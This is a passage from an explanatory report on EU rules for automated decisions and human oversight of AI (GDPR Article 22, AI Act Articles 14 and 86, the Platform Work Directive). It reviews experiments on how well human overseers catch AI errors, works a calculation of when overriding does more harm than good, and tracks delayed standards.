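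A company cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access to information when this would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found that incompatible with the GDPR.

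Both cases also show how slowly an individual right can work. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so, on the ground that the company had already explained enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years later, and the case still had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. OQ complained in October 2018 and also waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling.

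Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

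The applicant in 312th place could use this right even though a recruiter made the final choice. She could learn that the tool gave her 31 points and that the recruiter read only the applications above 80. But Article 86 does not entitle her to a review or a new decision. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people subject to a solely automated decision would mostly rely on the GDPR. And since it covers only high-risk systems, it will probably be of little practical use until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

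### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package of changes to the GDPR and other data laws. This data omnibus is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 22 would no longer begin with a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and would instead list the situations in which companies may take them. The three grounds would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

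AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also described the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The looser contract test may matter more in practice than the new opening. An applicant can currently argue that a bank does not need to automate a refusal that a loan officer could handle, and the proposal would remove that argument.

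Governments in the Council seem reluctant to change Article 22 of the GDPR. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise appeared to drop the proposed restructuring of the article. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft included a recital restating the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports reform, complained that the remaining GDPR reforms had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance.

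The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, highlights the Council's amendments on pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training, and does not mention Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament also has a position. In late October it had none, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 continues to apply as the CJEU has interpreted it.

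### Two models, tested on a refused loan

Article 22 and Article 14 both rely on people to limit what machines do, but they set different legal tests. As Baum and Laux read its wording, Article 22 tests whether a human was present in the chain that led to the decision, while Article 14 tests whether a human could oversee the system effectively. They argue that the Article 14 test can protect people better, because a human who approves a decision without reading it may satisfy Article 22.

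A loan is a good test case because both the GDPR and the AI Act cover it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists creditworthiness checks among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act. Suppose a bank's own model scores applications for an €8,000 loan, and a loan officer clicks to confirm each refusal without opening the file. On a literal reading, the click takes these refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would not make the bank's oversight effective under Article 14 of the AI Act. So far, the example supports Baum and Laux.

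But *SCHUFA* and the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines now leave less room for human approval without real review than the wording of Article 22 suggests. Under the guidelines, which the CJEU cites in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26 of the AI Act has a similar requirement for overseers. Baum and Laux do limit their criticism to what Article 22 seems to demand on its face.

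Which model helps the applicant more depends on what went wrong. If the bank's records attribute another person's unpaid debt to her, an overseer who watches refusal rates is unlikely to notice a single wrong file. The applicant will notice as soon as she learns that the debt counted against her, and she can then ask for a person to review the decision. Article 22 works well in this case, as long as she gets a proper explanation and has the energy to act on it.

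Suppose the model underrates everyone who has been self-employed for less than two years. The applicant may find out that her employment status lowered her score, but she can't see that the same thing happened to 300 other people. An overseer can find the pattern, for example by having a loan officer reassess a sample of refusals from scratch, and can then stop the model. Stopping it also protects people who would never have complained. This is the strongest case for Article 14, because patterns rarely emerge when people must invoke a right one by one.

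Even so, the overseer's discovery may not help the people the bank has already refused. Article 14 gives them no claim against her or the bank, and it does not require the bank to reopen their cases. Baum and Laux also compare oversight at its best with human participation at its worst. If the bank appoints an overseer who never looks at the dashboard, but a careful employee handles every appeal, Article 22 protects applicants better. They claim that well-implemented oversight *may* protect people more. The loan example supports this for faults in the model, but not for mistakes in one person's file.

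There is also a difference in timing, since Article 22 already applies to banks and Article 14 does not yet.

### Couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, combines both models for platform workers and is much more specific about what humans must do. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The directive's main rules on these algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

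Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing so. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use.

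Under the same article, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that is equally damaging. Consent does not lift this requirement, although it can lift the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR.

Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person they can discuss it with. The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, no later than the day they take effect. If a worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the platform has infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

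Some of the directive's rules address weaknesses in how the AI Act applies to the recruiter with 400 applications. Unlike the AI Act, the directive mentions staffing levels and protects an overseer who annoys her manager by overriding the system. It can be this specific partly because it covers a single sector where lawmakers already knew which decisions hurt people most. It cannot guarantee that the person who suspends an account has thought about the decision, but having to give written reasons the same day makes it riskier to approve a suspension without reading the case.

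For now, most of these workers cannot use the new rights. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in France cannot yet demand that a platform reply within two weeks. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

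Workers also have to notice a decision before they can contest it. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who remain available for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. A suspended account is easy to notice, but a worker who drops a few places in a search ranking every week receives no message and may assume that business is slow. The evaluation every two years might reveal such a pattern if the platform looks for it.

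## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Human overseers catch some AI errors, but in several recent experiments they caught fewer than half and also overturned correct outputs. People usually make better decisions with AI advice than without it. But when the AI is better at the task than they are, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. This matters because Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers to deal with risks that remain after a provider's other safeguards.

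Few of these experiments studied overseers in the Act's sense. Most gave people AI advice and let them make the final decision, which Baum and Laux call the constitutive role. But the experiments do show how well people can tell good outputs from bad ones, a skill overseers also need.

### Earlier research on automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias in settings such as aviation: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice.

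*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they made errors on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI system.

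Other researchers found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. There is also evidence of selective reliance, in which people accept advice that fits their existing beliefs. An overseer who did this would correct the AI only when its output conflicted with her beliefs, and would miss errors that fit them.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory system?

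In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers catch AI errors. The overseers were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants, doing sums for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models used neither attribute.

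Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. One group had no AI, another had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals paid little attention to either kind of advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation.

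Even so, the advice changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead, and also against Italians. The group with the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices, and a slight push in the same direction each time is enough to produce a pattern, even if every individual feels independent of the system.

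Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

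Choosing people for their skill at sums is not much like real recruitment, and nobody had trained these participants as overseers. In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, AI influenced people's choices much more. Participants picked three of five candidates, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The tasks and the form of the advice differed, so it is hard to say why one group largely ignored the AI and the other copied it. People did not reliably remove the bias in either experiment.

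The Commission's researchers discussed the AI Act in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) and concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it. They recommended monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

### People, AI and the two together

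*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper made two comparisons using Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in units of standard deviation.

People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The first result is encouraging, and it is the more relevant one when the law or good sense rules out fully automating a decision. The second comparison is closer to the question of whether adding a person makes an AI system more accurate, and it showed no improvement on average.

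Results varied widely between experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). For example, in two tasks from the same set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

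Results were worse when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) than when they created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance). Most uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, are closer to choosing between fixed options. On average, neither explaining the AI's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference.

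These experiments are old by the standards of AI. If newer models beat people at more tasks, overseers will more often be in the position of the participants who read hotel reviews. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether someone could spot a rare and serious failure, which is arguably the main reason to have an overseer.

### Experiments with newer systems

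Medical trials with large language models show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied when doctors change their minds. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

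It seems that citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the doctors' own judgments decided which group a case fell into, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The possible effect is still worrying, because Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret a system's output, and showing sources is an obvious way to help them.

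AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, so people checking their work have more to read and fewer obvious signs of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. They either ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread the evidence they found.

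Better presentation does not necessarily make people more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify that work. With a standard display of the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

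Two further experiments measured how many errors people noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17% of cases) as when it was wrong (21%).

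*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of AI agents in three laboratory experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These figures understate what a person could find alone, because the agents caught many errors themselves. They also don't show what kind of errors the person found. In one case, the agents' measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and the person noticed because the results looked scientifically odd, whereas the agents mostly diagnosed problems through code and logs.

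### What helped

Feedback is one of the more promising conditions for catching AI errors. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out how often the AI had been right.

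When participants had explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero. This compares different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself, so another difference between them could explain the result. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because explanations are only useful if people can find out which ones to believe.

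Such feedback is hard to get in recruitment. An employer may learn after a year that someone it hired was a poor choice, but it almost never learns that someone it rejected would have been a good one. Spain's AI agency recommends planting test cases, which would supply the missing feedback.

Another approach is to have the person and the AI judge separately and then combine their judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups made up of both doctors and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and AI tend to make different errors. The person's separate judgment has to count in the final decision. Asking her to write it down first is not enough, because the doctors who used CORA did that and some still gave up correct answers once they saw the AI's.

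People may also need help understanding what oversight involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most workshop participants asked to oversee an AI system that graded tests started grading all the tests themselves. Later they thought of more selective strategies, such as checking tests with zero or full marks, or cases where a few missing points would make a student fail. A recruiter with 400 applications could similarly concentrate on applicants just below the interview threshold and on unusual CVs.

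### When an overseer adds more errors than she removes

An overseer can catch some of an AI system's errors and still increase the total by overriding correct decisions. Suppose the system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. The overseer catches 30% of these, so she corrects 15 and leaves 35. She also wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 73.

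In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after oversight is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. This is lower than *e* only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

An overseer reduces the total number of errors only if she removes more than she adds. If the AI gets 5% of outputs wrong and she catches 30% of those errors, she must override less than about 1.6% of correct outputs. If the AI improves and gets only 0.5% wrong, the limit falls to about 0.15%, or roughly one correct output in 660. An overseer whose skill and care stay the same can therefore go from reducing errors to increasing them as the system improves.

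Overriding every rating that the experts in *EduPanel* objected to would have improved the results only if the system was wrong more than about 18% of the time. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases. The doctors' final answers were right in 608. The third row of the table treats each final answer as a decision to accept or override CORA.

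| Case | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review | Highest tolerable override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 5% AI errors, 1,000 decisions | 50 | 15 (30%) | 38 (4%) | 73 | 1.6% |
| Illustration, 0.5% AI errors, 1,000 decisions | 5 | 1.5 (30%) | 39.8 (4%) | 43.3 | 0.15% |
| Doctors with CORA, 736 decisions | 92 | 31 (34%) | 67 (10.4%) | 128 | 4.8% |

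In this experiment, the AI helped the doctors a lot, but it would have scored better without them. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions from existing medical tests, and doctors seeing real patients aren't given a list of possible answers.

The calculation counts all errors equally. If missing an AI error did ten times as much harm as overriding a correct output, the overseer in the first row would do more good than harm, because the 15 errors she caught would outweigh the 38 she added. The calculation also treats each decision separately, although an overseer who recognises a pattern can have the system fixed and prevent many later errors. But it may overstate her value by assuming that she stays equally alert as errors become rare, which is doubtful. Apart from accuracy, people may also want human oversight so that someone answers for a decision.

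### Green's critique and a reply

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) sets out his argument and extends it. Green argues that such policies assume, without checking, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the safeguard does not work, but officials can still point to it when they adopt a flawed system, which makes the system look legitimate. In Green's words, the policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to prevent it may well get the blame.

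The second half of this argument is about incentives, so measuring average accuracy does not settle it. An overseer who slightly improves decisions could still do harm overall if her presence persuaded an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected. Wilson and colleagues suggest the term "humanwashing" for describing a system as having a human in the loop mainly to make it look good.

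The AI Act gives some protection against companies substituting a human check for a reliable product. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human check does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and the provider must still manage risks and ensure accuracy. A company could still make the substitution informally, by releasing a mediocre ranking tool and relying on the customer's recruiters to notice its mistakes, but the experiments give little reason to expect that they would.

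Researchers who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in 2025 accept that oversight often fails, but argue that it can work if organisations design it properly (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). They define it as "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so naming an overseer does not show that it works.

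They give five preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. For the recruiter with 400 applications, these would mean:

- **Information availability.** She can see the original CVs and the text that the tool extracted from them, not only the scores.
- **Information detection.** She can notice the relevant signs in the time she has, for example because the screen marks CVs that the tool could not read properly.
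- **Information interpretation.** She knows what a warning means and what counts as a problem serious enough to act on.
- **Oversight capability.** She has the skill, the authority and the willingness to change the ranking.
- **Intervention feasibility.** Changing it is possible in practice, without so much effort or cost that she would avoid it.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies and overrides bad outputs. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This distinction weakens a common argument against human oversight based on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which tested for synergy, the hardest of the three goals. An overseer could fail that test and still be valuable when the system breaks down.

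In the researchers' framework, several people can share oversight. A recruiter might correct individual results, while a developer looks for patterns across thousands of them and a compliance officer enforces the rules. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to learn before the system goes live. They tested whether the framework helps people think through an oversight arrangement, but have not shown that overseers who meet all five preconditions catch more errors.

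They also concede a good deal to Green, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. They add that people who rely on AI get less practice and may, over time, lose the expertise they need to check it. The main disagreement seems to be about what to assume about a particular arrangement before there is evidence on it. Existing experiments support Green's scepticism about untrained people with little feedback. Whether trained overseers with enough time do much better is still largely untested.

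### Naming automation bias in law

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, and they see problems with how it does so.

Laux and Ruschemeier first object that awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. A provider might treat the duty as a requirement to notify, and put a paragraph about the bias in the manual. They argue that the Act demands more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so measures should make the bias less likely. Some of the best measures, such as a lighter workload, might not raise awareness at all. The experiment with Italian and German professionals also suggests that a warning may achieve little. The researchers told one group that the system could lead them to discriminate,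 but its advice still shifted their choices against women.

The Act names only this one bias, but overseers can also cause harm by rejecting correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may have an incentive to make overseers reject too many outputs rather than too few. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this deliberately to keep decisions in human hands. But the more accurate a system is, the fewer wrongful overrides it takes to cancel out the benefit of all the errors the overseer catches, as the calculation above shows.

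Their second objection is that the Act imposes the awareness duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. Psychologists also attribute automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and whether people must account for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that courts could read Article 26 together with the awareness duty and require deployers to address the bias as well, but a deployer could still argue otherwise.

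The duty would also be hard to enforce. A recruiter who follows one bad recommendation may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have considered the case carefully and made an ordinary mistake. Proving a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and recreating them in an experiment would be slow and expensive.

Catching an error also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool misses the provider's target. Yet one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's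 80% threshold.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions people worked under, including the time stamps on their decisions. In the case of the 400 applications, an expert could show that the recruiter had 36 seconds for each one. That would be good evidence that the employer had arranged its oversight badly, but it would not prove that the applicant in 312th place missed out on an interview because of automation bias.

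## How is the AI Act meant to cover future systems?

EU lawmakers tried in two ways to keep the AI Act workable as AI changes. They tied most of its rules to what people use AI for, whatever the technique behind it, and they let the Commission and the standards bodies update many details without a new law. However, only new legislation can change the wording of Article 14, on human oversight. The record so far is mixed. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through the negotiations, and in 2026 they postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the supporting standards were late.

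### Why lawmakers wanted rules that could adapt

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period. Laws that take years to pass have trouble keeping up with technology that changes much faster, which scholars call the pacing problem.

Faster legislation would solve only part of the problem. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, also point to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is fairly easy to control, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to control.

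For example, few people in 2021 could have predicted what would go wrong when the tool that ranks 400 job applications uses a language model to write a two-sentence reason for every score. If lawmakers wait ten years to find out, employers may no longer have the staff who used to read applications, and a rule requiring someone to read them will meet much more resistance.

The Commission's guidance on good lawmaking recommends less prescriptive rules, so that a law does not lock in one technical solution. The main way to do this is *technology neutrality*, which means regulating the uses and effects of technologies without singling out one technique.

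### A definition without a list of techniques

In the 2021 proposal, software counted as AI if its developers had used a technique on an attached list, such as machine learning, logic-based methods or statistical methods. The Commission could have updated that list by itself. The final Act has no list. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system with these features:

- It is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.
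- It may adapt after people start using it.
- For explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The most important word in the Act's definition of an AI system is "infers". According to Recital 12, the ability to infer distinguishes AI from simpler software, and the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore does not cover a spreadsheet that deducts ten points from every applicant without a degree, but it does cover a model that has learned from past hiring decisions to do much the same. A model that never changes after its release still counts, because the definition makes adaptation optional.

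The definition seems likely to suit future systems. Lawmakers settled it after ChatGPT appeared, so its coverage of chatbots is weak evidence of this, but it also covers agents that plan and act over many steps, which were still rudimentary then. It works less well in borderline cases. An applicant rejected by the spreadsheet may be treated as unfairly as one rejected by the model, but only the second could benefit from Article 14. Dropping the list made the wording more general, but it also removed the Commission's power to adjust the definition. The Commission can now only issue guidelines on what it means.

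### Rules that depend on purpose

The definition decides only whether a system is AI. For the uses listed in Annex III, whether Article 14 applies depends on the system's intended purpose, so it covers a tool for ranking job applicants whether the tool runs on a small statistical model, a large language model or a method not yet invented. This is probably the most durable part of the Act's design, because the reasons for protecting job applicants change more slowly than the software.

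But this approach works only if the provider has a particular purpose in mind. A company that releases a model able to write poems, debug code and assess CVs has not chosen any one of these uses. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) explains that powerful general-purpose models therefore risked falling outside rules modelled on product-safety law.

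The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council included general-purpose AI in its December 2022 position, Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Lewis and colleagues see these changes as a clear example of the pacing problem.

The 2021 definition could already cover a large language model, since machine learning was on its list. The design failed in its risk tiers, which had no suitable place for such a model, and the Commission could not have created a place by delegated act. Slow lawmaking helped in this case, because if Parliament and the Council had passed the proposal within a year, they would have had to legislate again almost immediately.

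### Who can update what

Several tools let the EU adapt the Act or its application after adoption. They differ in who can use them and how much they can change.

| Tool | Who uses it | How fast | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the high-risk list (Articles 7 and 97) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, which either can extend to six, plus preparation | The eight areas in Annex III, the bans, or the wording of Article 14 |
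| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | The European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Several years so far | The legal requirements, which providers may also meet in other ways |
| Guidelines (Article 96) | The Commission | No vote needed, but often late | The text of the Act or a court's reading of it |
| Regulatory sandbox (Article 57) | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | Once an authority and a company agree on a plan | The rules for other companies |
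| Periodic review (Article 112) | The Commission | Yearly for the bans and high-risk uses, less often for the rest | Anything by itself, since it leads only to reports and proposals |
| New legislation | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, over three years for the Act | The EU treaties and fundamental rights |

### Standards that came late

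Article 14 requires "appropriate" interface tools and "commensurate" measures. Harmonised standards should turn these terms into instructions that engineers can follow, and standards bodies can revise the standards as technology changes. If a provider follows a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has checked that the standard accurately reflects the Act and had a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal.

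Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing the standards. They share a technical committee on AI called JTC 21. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. According to a timeline published by the Council of the EU, the first deadline was April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

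In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional fast track. A draft standard that does well in its public enquiry can skip the final formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but an objection to the first version may not change that version.

Human oversight has taken longer to standardize than some other topics. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists an earlier plan for a single document, prEN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Its comment period closed in November 2024, and the committee later split up the material. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1 that went to public enquiry in May 2026, covers only logging.

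Part 3 of the draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, five days after Article 14 would have started to apply under the original timetable. The enquiry ran until 7 October.

The standard on quality management suggests how long the remaining steps may take. Its enquiry was about to start in late October 2025. The standards bodies adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. These steps took about a year. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be usable around August 2027, about four months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment tools. A provider can design its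 product from the draft, but this is risky because the text may change.

Lewis and colleagues note that writing these standards is long, technical work, so most participants come from large multinational companies, while small firms, academics and civil society groups struggle to keep up. Standards bodies also tend to deal with ethics and fundamental rights in technical reports that set no requirements. A complainant to the European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about transparency in the standards bodies and the mix of experts in JTC 21.

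These concerns matter especially for human oversight. Engineers can settle how a system should record its actions, but deciding how many applications one recruiter should have to check in a day also involves cost and fairness. The applicants have a stake in the answer, but they may find it hard even to read the proposed rules, since DIN sells its edition of the oversight draft from €105.20. The CJEU has recognised an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, but the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have gone to court over the consequences.

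If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41, which give the same presumption of conformity. This is a sensible fallback, but it did not keep the high-risk rules on schedule. When lawmakers postponed those rules, they listed common specifications among the things that were late.

### Guidelines and sandboxes

Guidelines should be quicker, since the Commission can issue them without a vote in Parliament. But the Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines on high-risk classification, which still seem to be in draft.

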